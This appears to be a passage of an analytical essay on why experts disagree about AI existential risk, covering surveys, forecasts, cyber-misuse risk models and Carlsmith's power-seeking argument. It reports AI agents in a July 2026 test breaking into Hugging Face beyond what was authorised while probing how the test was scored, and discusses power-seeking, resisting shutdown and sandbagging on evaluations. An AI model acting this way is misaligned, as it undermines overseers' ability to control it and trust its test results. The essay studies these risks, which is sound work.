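Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals disappeared from most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. This last difference is hard to place in the matrix, because someone who distrusts every long argument about the future does not necessarily have a rival model, and a better version of the argument may not change their mind.

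Readers disputed that interpretation in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. One objected that calling this a difference in worldview requires knowing whether the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that predicting a break with historical precedent takes a longer argument than predicting that things will continue as before. If so, the length of a person's argument depends on what she is trying to prove and is little evidence of how she usually thinks.

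Forecasting records have not settled the matter either. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the original tournament's short-term questions were known. Superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

### A wider survey

The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so its study cannot show how common either view is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than one in ten were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical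 concepts.

Field identifies two worldviews in the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think future AI systems will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to think sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

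The survey is weaker evidence for two camps of experts than the labels suggest. Field found the worldviews by drawing a network that connects beliefs whose ratings were correlated, so the method groups beliefs rather than people. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which belongs to the "agent" view, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, which belongs to the "tool" view. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, and many experts apparently take a position between the two views.

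Many respondents were also unfamiliar with *instrumental convergence*, an argument for AI risk which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The less familiar people were with it, the more they tended to think the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

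That may be true of some respondents, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Unfamiliarity does not easily explain the views of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the opposing arguments well, but ended at 0.12%. Field's respondents also read a short passage, in most cases about the dangers of advanced technology, and their views barely changed. Unfamiliarity is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the matrix, because an expert who has never met an argument cannot say which part of it she doubts. If a panel asked Field's respondents to locate their uncertainty about instrumental convergence, many would make up an answer on the spot.

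### Rival pictures of AI risk

Survey statements give only hints of what people think will happen and why. Some writers have set out their whole picture. The one that best fits the "tool" pole is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they contrast their view with both utopian and dystopian visions, which they say tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

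*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides for the paper use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as an example of new methods and capabilities, and a code editor that uses AI as an example of a product built on them. Adoption follows when individuals begin to make simple apps with AI, and later people adapt what they do to the technology. Narayanan stresses the large gap between an AI system and a useful product, and points out that tests of the system do not show whether the product is useful. On this view, impressive test results may reveal little about how soon AI will transform society.

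Risk modellers such as Touzet and colleagues would accept part of this, since they treat test scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual concept of "superintelligence", a system far more capable than people, is incoherent. Proposing a different probability doesn't answer that objection, because if the concept is incoherent, a model of AI risk should have no variable for it, much as the engineer's model of the river has no variable for houses.

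The opposing picture centres on misaligned power-seeking. Developers try to give an AI system certain goals, but it ends up with somewhat different ones. If instrumental convergence holds, resources will be useful for almost any goal the system has, and being switched off will hinder most of them. A capable enough system might then gather resources and resist correction without being asked to, and people could lose control of it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has set out the argument as a series of premises, each with a probability. In this picture, the developer's intentions and the system's actual goals are separate variables, and the gap between them causes the harm. Social institutions appear mainly as a possible defence.

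Both pictures include misalignment, but in different roles. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses it alongside accidents, arms races and misuse, and argues that treating AI as a normal technology leads to fundamentally different conclusions about how to reduce these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and use resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Someone who expects AI systems to seek power may also welcome resilience, but is likely to put alignment first, since a system that resists correction could undermine other defences. A government with a limited budget would therefore need to know which picture it was relying on.

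Critics have attacked the essay's central comparison. Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes many of the same arguments with another year of evidence. The 2026 piece also suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that has no bearing on whether it is right. The two sides disagree about which earlier cases AI resembles, and someone who compares it to electricity will look for different causes of harm than someone who compares it to a more intelligent species.

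*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, adds a picture that does not fit between these two. It distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. One of Field's respondents made a similar point, saying the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms, such as fake news that erodes a common view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more conflict. A model of decisive catastrophe may need only one system and one path to disaster, while an accumulative model has to include several harms and how they aggravate one another, and may have no single moment at which control is lost.

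These disputes can be divided more finely than by picture. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the opposing sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The argument over whether superintelligence is coherent would be definitional, and the one over whether capable systems resist being switched off would be causal. A factual dispute may need only a measurement, but definitional disputes have to be settled first, because people who mean different things by "superintelligence" cannot be estimating the same probability.

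### Disputes about speed

Much of the debate is about dates and rates, and here the two sides may well share a model. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main points on which their groups differed:

- how long it will take until AI systems far exceed people in every relevant field;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI system;
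- how adequately society will respond to the dangers.

One could put all four into a single model and ask each group what values it would assign. Even a large disagreement would then be an ordinary disagreement within that model.

The same participants' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The concerned group expected most of that risk to fall before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly, so the two groups might expect similar events at different speeds. But the thousand-year question was also broader, since it counted a halving of the human population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The groups may have agreed more because the period was longer,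 because the question included milder harms, or both.

Little of the gap between the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 comes from different dates for powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, the total risk is the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe by that date. Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of arrival puts the second chance at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but the arrival forecasts are so close that nearly all the disagreement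 has to be about whether powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 once it arrived.

Both groups share a model only in the narrow sense that they could both accept the formula *a* × *b*. The term *b* covers everything that happens after powerful AI arrives, including what goals it has, whether anyone can stop it and what governments do. The experts can therefore disagree about *b* without sharing a model of those events, just as the engineer and the geologist can disagree about the probability of a flood without sharing a model of what would cause it.

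The two groups were also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take about 350 more years to become the dominant force. A modeller could represent the delay with a single slow rate, but she would still have to explain what holds AI back for so long. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap between the two dates as a question for further research.

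Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with their critics also mixes disagreements within a model with disagreements about the model itself. A critic who accepts their three stages but expects businesses to adopt AI in five years instead of thirty disagrees within the model, and adoption figures could largely settle the matter. A critic who thinks AI systems will soon do the inventing, build the products and put them to use without waiting for people disagrees about how the stages relate to each other. Both would say that AI is moving faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think, so a survey with questions only about dates would put them on the same side.

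### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and the break-in was one. It does not by itself answer their METR question, which required evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

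Each side can explain the incident without changing its view. Someone who expects AI to seek power can point out that the agents went beyond what anyone had authorised because it was useful for their task. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, even for agents that don't want power for its own sake. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can agree that the agents did something dangerous, but call it a containment failure of a kind that security engineers know how to investigate and repair. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether better containment reliably stops such behaviour or more capable agents keep finding ways around it.

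The 2023 participants also disagreed about how they would react to a finding of dangerous abilities. Almost all said that a yes on the METR question would make them more worried. But one sceptic expected the discovery to lead people to strengthen their safeguards, and noted that the abilities might be very weak. A few of the concerned participants thought it would be somewhat reassuring that evaluators had caught the behaviour by 2030. Participants were reacting to different parts of the same event, and their reactions did not split strictly by group.

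Evidence that alarms everyone can still widen the gap between their forecasts. If evaluators found all three abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median pair described earlier would go from 22.7 points apart to about 30. In ratios, the two groups would move closer, since a tenfold rise is impossible for someone who starts at 25%. Whether the break-in narrowed the dispute therefore depends on how the gap is measured as well as on how people reacted. Public statements are poor evidence of a change on either measure, because a person can sound more alarmed without changing her estimate much. To find out, the same people would have to repeat the forecasts they made before July 2026 and explain which part of their reasoning had changed.

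### Four test statements

Four uncertainties from these disputes can serve as tests for any scheme of classification:

- A: How much does an AI system raise the success rate of one step in a cyberattack?
- B: How fast do defenders adapt?
- C: Will capable AI systems seek power that their developers did not intend?
- D: Is AI better analysed as an autonomous agent or as an ordinary technology that institutions absorb?

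Statement A should be the easiest, because experts can name the step from a shared catalogue and researchers can measure the effect in a trial, at least for a given system and group of attackers. Statement B also comes from cybersecurity but is harder to fit into existing models. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume a fixed defence, whereas real defenders respond during an attack and change their practices from month to month.

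People have arguments about statement C but no shared list of steps. Just over half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. That claim is close to C, but it does not specify how capable a system must be or what counts as power. Two people could agree on C and still disagree about whether loss of control is likely, because power-seeking that people notice and stop may do little harm.

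Statement D is about which of the other questions matter most. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology may regard unintended power-seeking as a product fault that companies will find and fix before it spreads, so B is central for her and C is minor. Someone who thinks of AI as an autonomous agent believes the system may respond to the attempt to fix it, so she has to answer C before she can say much about B.

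## Does the classification work where a risk model exists?

Statement A, about how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack, has no location until somebody writes down the steps. Researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators did so in two papers from December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. Most of the uncertainties in these models have a clear place in the Walker matrix, partly because the researchers settled several disputable questions about structure before they asked any expert for a number.

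### From an attack to a yearly loss

The method starts with scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations and keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI. The nine they modelled range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Every scenario uses the same formula:

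expected yearly damage = number of attacking groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000. Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as gaining access, running the gang's own code and obtaining administrator rights. They include only steps whose failure would stop the attack.

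They then estimate a baseline, the value each factor would have if attackers got no real benefit from AI. The evidence comes mostly from incident reports, government agencies and security companies. To count the gangs, for example, they suppose about 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations and roughly 200 of them are the right size. They narrow this down further to a most likely number of 10 gangs, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40.

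To add AI, they connect each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. Experts imagine a system that can reliably solve one task and all easier ones, and estimate how often a gang with full access to it would succeed at a given step. They repeat this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, and do the same for the number of gangs and the other quantities. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate everything again, a procedure called a Delphi study.

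The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to make them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five specialists.

AI can change any of the four factors in the formula. Murray and colleagues call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a larger total number of attempts "volume uplift". They also look for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims. There is no formula for target uplift, so they compare pairs of scenarios that differ only in the victim's size.

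The last stage combines the estimates. The researchers turn each expert's range for a probability into a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use a relative of it, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

In each run, a Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with those of other experts. The results form a distribution of expected yearly damage, from which an analyst can read an interval.

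As a simplified example of such an interval, suppose each gang makes 30 attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, all invented numbers. With 10 gangs, the expected damage is $12 million a year. If only the number of gangs is uncertain, with the published range of 1 to 40, the 90% interval for expected damage runs from $1.2 million to $48 million. The simulation calculates this kind of interval when every factor is uncertain at once.

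### Results

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per group was not the largest contributor in any of them. Murray and colleagues present these results mainly as multiples of the baseline. They intend them to illustrate what the method can do, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

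In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. For example, if the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 49, the PERT formula gives a mean of 15. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 6 and 14, the mean falls to 10. The expected damage then drops by a third, even though the estimator has not judged that AI would reduce the number of gangs.

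Human and simulated experts both made estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, so the two sets can be compared for that case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. When the model multiplied all the estimates together, the increase in risk was much larger with the human experts' estimates than with the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human average was above the middle half of the human distribution, so a minority of very high values strongly influenced it.

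### How much the structure matters

All these figures depend on how the model combines the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one does not change the chance of succeeding at another, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If they are perfectly correlated, so that anyone who succeeds at one step succeeds at them all, the attack succeeds 60% of the time.

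If an AI system raises the success rate of every step to 70% and the steps are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Changing all five parameters roughly doubles the probability, while changing the structure multiplies it by almost eight.

The structure also affects how important AI seems. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the same improvement raises the probability only from 0.6 to 0.7. Two analysts could agree exactly about statement A for every step, and one would report that AI doubles the damage while the other reported an increase of one-sixth. (With the invented figures above, both would expect AI to add roughly the same amount, $13 million or $15 million a year, but to very different baselines.)

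Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the target companies have good security throughout, and attackers pass each step there with probability 0.3. The other half have poor security, and the probability there is 0.9. The average for each step is still 0.6, but the probability that a whole attack succeeds is now the average of 0.3⁵ and 0.9⁵, or about 0.30.

Murray and colleagues don't assume that the steps are independent. They ask how likely each step is to succeed, given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer however the steps are related, provided each one accounts for all the earlier steps. In the example with two kinds of company, the correct probabilities rise from 0.6 at the first step to 0.89 at the last, because attackers who reach the last step are nearly always inside a poorly defended company.

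The expert has to make this adjustment in her head. If she forgets and gives 0.6 every time, the product is 0.08 instead of 0.30. If she assumes only that the attacker passed the previous step, and not the ones before it, she will give 0.75 for each step after the first, and the product is 0.19. The published ransomware scenario reduces the problem by specifying how well the target defends itself, but companies with the same level of defense still differ. Someone who reads only the finished estimates cannot tell which question the expert answered, so her misunderstanding about structure would look like an ordinary parameter value.

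### The matrix filled in

Neither paper uses the Walker matrix, but both discuss their limitations in enough detail to fill it in. In the table below, the benchmark score is the input, and everything experts estimate is a parameter.

| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | None | Which attacks to model; whether to count harm other than money | Attacks that only AI would make possible | Epistemic |
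| Model structure | None | How to divide an attack into steps; how defenders respond; whether easier attacks attract more gangs | Routes to success that nobody has listed | Epistemic |
| Model, technical | Error from a limited number of simulation runs | None | Undetected mistakes in the program | Epistemic |
| Inputs | Benchmark score of an existing AI system | Scores of future systems; whether safeguards keep attackers from using them | Abilities that the tests failed to reveal | Epistemic |
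| Parameters | Experts' ranges, such as 20% to 90% for running code on a victim's computers | Whether to rely on human or simulated experts | Success rates of attacks that nobody reports | Both |
| Outcome | Distribution of expected yearly damage | Separate results for existing AI and for AI that solves every benchmark task | Extreme losses; total damage from all kinds of cyberattack | Both |

Another analyst might move some of these entries. The simulated experts' tendency to give narrow ranges is in the parameter row because it affects parameter values, but she could reasonably call it a technical fault in the software that generates the ranges. She might also count defenders' response as context, because the two headings overlap.

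Dividing an attack into steps belongs under structure because the same researchers have done it in different ways. An earlier study by several of them, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), models a phishing attack with only six components, including the number of attackers and the damage. One step in that model, achieving the attackers' objectives, covers four separate tactics in the MITRE catalogue. Murray and colleagues explain that an expert can estimate a narrow step more easily, but a detailed model will leave out some routes that the expert would have included in a broader estimate, perhaps without noticing.

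The table is mainly useful for showing how little the simulation covers. The simulation turns the experts' ranges, the statistical entry in the parameter row, into the distribution in the outcome row. The researchers deal with one other uncertainty, the ability of future AI systems, by reporting separate results, much as Wong and Keller did with their flood scenarios. The interval leaves out nearly all the other uncertainties. For example, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If AI doubled the chance of success, and this attracted 50% more gangs, the damage would triple, but a model without that link would show it only doubling.

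The distinction between the two natures also affects how to read the result, because the simulation covers uncertainty about averages but leaves out variation from year to year. A 90% interval for expected yearly damage therefore won't necessarily contain the actual damage in nine years out of ten. One catastrophic attack could push a year's losses far above the interval even if every estimate was correct. The researchers recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

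A security agency could use the table to decide which kind of work to commission. Better crime statistics would improve the estimate of the number of gangs, and a code review might find mistakes in the program, but neither would show how defenders will respond. The table does not show which work to do first. The researchers tried to rank the four factors by their contribution to the uncertainty in total risk, and found that all four contributed to a similar degree.

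### Adding the defenders

Jackson and colleagues compare this scenario-based approach with another proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a regulator or developer would not accept. The two approaches overlap, because Murray and colleagues also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, though deliberately sparse ones. With these networks, they can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds but not, for instance, how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other.

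A fuller network can include the defences themselves. In the example with two kinds of company, the quality of a company's security would be a node with an arrow to each of the five steps. The expert would give one probability for well-defended companies and another for poorly defended ones, and the network would calculate the 0.30, so she would no longer need to adjust for security in her head. The network could also use new evidence. If an attacker passes the first step, the probability that the company has poor security rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the forecast for the remaining steps rises with it. Jackson and colleagues count this kind of updating and the explicit display of causal assumptions among the main advantages of Bayesian networks.

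The main drawback is the number of estimates needed. A step needs two probabilities if it depends on one yes-or-no condition, and 32 (2⁵) if it depends on five. Jackson and colleagues say that large networks are hard to compute and to fill with well-calibrated expert judgements. Murray and colleagues kept their networks small for similar reasons.

Adding defences to a Bayesian network still does not show how attackers and defenders react to each other, because the network cannot contain loops. A modeller can represent these reactions by copying the network for each month and drawing arrows from one month's attacks to the next month's defences, and from those defences to later attacks. She then needs estimates of how quickly each side reacts, but there is little public data on either.

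### Where the four statements go

The table below places the four test statements in the published scenario models and in a network extended with defences and monthly copies.

| Statement | Published scenario models | Extended network |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI's effect on one step | Parameter, for most steps | Parameter |
| B: speed of defenders' adaptation | Structure or context, as an omission | Parameter |
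| C: unintended power-seeking | Context, as a missing kind of attacker | The same, unless the modeller adds AI attackers |
| D: autonomous agent or ordinary technology | No cell | No cell |

Statement A stays in the parameter row, except in some scenarios when it concerns reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about a target. In those scenarios, Murray and colleagues set the success rate of reconnaissance at 100%, because an attack cannot begin without it. AI may be very good at reconnaissance, but the model can represent this only through higher success rates at later steps. An expert answering statement A for reconnaissance would therefore have no number to change.

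The location of statement B depends on the model. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say their models can be extended. In the network with two kinds of company, part of B becomes a number, the share of companies with good security. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from 0.30 to 0.12. B is about how fast the share will rise, so representing it also requires the monthly copies.

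Statement C doesn't fit naturally into these models, because in all nine scenarios people carry out the attack and use AI as a tool. Murray and colleagues do mention an AI agent as a possible new kind of attacker, and concede that their way of choosing scenarios favoured attacks that have been common in the past. An analyst could therefore record C as a gap in the context row. C could also affect the inputs. A system that wanted to keep its abilities might hide them during tests, which is called "sandbagging", and the benchmark score would then be too low in every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues warn that sandbagging could outweigh every other parameter in the models. It is only a small part of C, though, and a system could seek power without hiding anything.

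The researchers believe their method would also work for loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they note that such scenarios have no baseline without AI, so their usual measure of uplift, the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, would mean dividing by zero. They would instead have to estimate the absolute probability of each step, with no historical rate to start from.

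People can use the cyber models without taking a position on statement D. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology and someone who expects it to become an autonomous agent can both accept that criminals will use it. This probably makes agreement much easier to reach here than elsewhere, but the models cannot help to settle D, because they describe a kind of harm that both sides already expect. Murray and colleagues also explicitly make no claim that the method applies to diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, though some experts worry most about these slower social harms.

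### What the experts had to accept

The classification works for A, and for B once defenders are in the model, provided that everyone accepts the framework's three assumptions: that an attack fails if any step fails, that benchmark performance is a reasonable guide to what criminals could do with an AI system, and that money is an adequate measure of the harm. All three are open to dispute. For example, neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), although AI helped most in the phishing scenario.

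The nine participants received a finished structure and supplied numbers for it, so the study does not show how many experts would have chosen this framework themselves. Even then, one participant gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a completed model may pull their estimates towards it, and suggest that several experts could instead build their own models and look for a consensus.

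Murray and colleagues ran one check on the review process. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons given for them. They told him only that some values might be false. They had lowered one probability, the chance that attackers could collect the data they wanted, from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle. His comments on the other two were also closer to the original values than to the false ones. This is limited evidence, because there was only one reviewer and he knew that something might be wrong, but it suggests that an expert can spot a bad number in a model someone else built. The check did not test the model's structure, which would have required removing a real step or inserting a false one.

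## Can an argument be classified as if it were a model?

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides its argument about power-seeking into separate parts and gives a probability for each. Loss of control has no catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks, but this argument looks enough like a risk model to try in the Walker matrix. Carlsmith, who wrote the paper at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said he cared less about any particular number than about helping people to disagree productively. Twelve reviewers later published comments and their own probabilities.

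### Six premises

The argument is about "APS systems", which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans to pursue objectives, based on a picture of how the world works. They also have strategic awareness, meaning this picture is reasonably accurate about what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

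Each premise in the table concerns the period up to 2070. Each credence is Carlsmith's degree of belief in that premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
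| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion in total. | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The six credences multiply to 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

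Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, because developers select systems for how they behave in training and do not directly control their objectives. But it may be easier to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. He also expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems deceive their developers. For premise 1, he relies on forecasts of AI progress and invites readers to substitute their own. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%.

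### The argument in the matrix

If the chain of premises is the model, each location has an entry.

| Location | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The 2070 deadline; what counts as an existential catastrophe; the restriction to unintended power-seeking, which leaves out misuse |
| Model structure | The six premises, their order, and the assumption that a catastrophe requires all of them |
| Model, technical | Slips in the multiplication |
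| Inputs | Evidence from outside the argument, such as forecasts of AI progress |
| Parameters | The six credences |
| Outcome | About 5%, or roughly 1% to 40% with low or high credences throughout |

The context row matters when someone compares this estimate with others. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration estimated the chance of extinction or an extreme collapse. Carlsmith would probably count it as a catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power and left billions of people alive and comfortable, but that outcome would fall outside the forecasters' definition.

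The levels are harder to assign because the matrix has no column for how stable a probability is. A credence of 65% looks like statistical uncertainty, but Carlsmith calls his overall estimate highly unstable and says it moves between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

The translation works well for people who accept the premises and differ over the numbers. If a reader agrees with him on everything except premise 5, which she puts at 90% instead of 40%, her total is 11.6%. This is a within-model disagreement, and both of them know they need to discuss whether people could still contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. One of the published reviews comes fairly close to this case. The reviewer gave the same credences for premises 2, 3 and 4, but only 25% for premise 1, 20% for premise 5 and 50% for premise 6. His total was 0.5%, about a tenth of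 the original. The three differences contributed about equally, reducing the total by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9.

Comparing premises can also reveal a disagreement that is hard to see in the totals. In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the same argument and put the overall risk at 1%, which may seem close to the report's 5%. Their median credences were higher than the report's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) but much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Multiplying the medians within each half suggests that they thought it twice as likely as the report did that people would have strong reasons to build powerful systems that are hard to align, but about fifty times less likely that this would then lead to catastrophe. Medians do not combine exactly, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

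Premise 6 fits the parameter row less well. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends partly on what kind of future the AI systems would create, and partly on what the reader values. Carlsmith also lets readers use their own definition of catastrophe. A reader who gives premise 6 only 40% might be more optimistic about what AI systems would do with power, or might have a narrower definition. Her optimism would belong under parameters in the matrix and her definition under context, but we can't separate the two from a single number.

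The author's own change of mind cannot be located in particular premises, because in his 2022 note he says that his probabilities have shifted but gives only the new total. Doubling the probability of premise 5 to 80% would bring the product above 10%, but so would many combinations of smaller changes. A matrix completed from the two totals could show only that the outcome had changed.

### Readers who divide the question differently

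Premises in ordinary language are less definite than the terms of the flood formula. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form for the report's reviewers, asks for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind, but thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous. Two readers can therefore clearly disagree about the overall probability even if it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by any of the premises.

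*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2021), shows how this happens. The report's appendix includes a shorter version of the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible, they are much harder to align than to misalign, and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. The report gives these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

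Soares's numbers are not directly comparable with the report's because, as he explains, he uses his own concept of a dangerous AI system. The main feature of such a system is that it can reason long and deeply enough to reach, for example, dangerous nanotechnology. He attaches less importance to strategic awareness and suspects that his planning condition is weaker than the report's. He adds that this substitution may account for some of the apparent disagreement and may also have moved some of it from one premise to another. A table that compared only his 95% with the report's 35% would not show these differences.

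Others have divided the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims that are similar but not identical to the six premises, and includes a table for translating between them. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or deployment. A reader who doubts this can reject that one claim. In the six-premise version, the same doubt would probably fall under premise 1, along with doubts about what the technology will be able to do and what it will cost.

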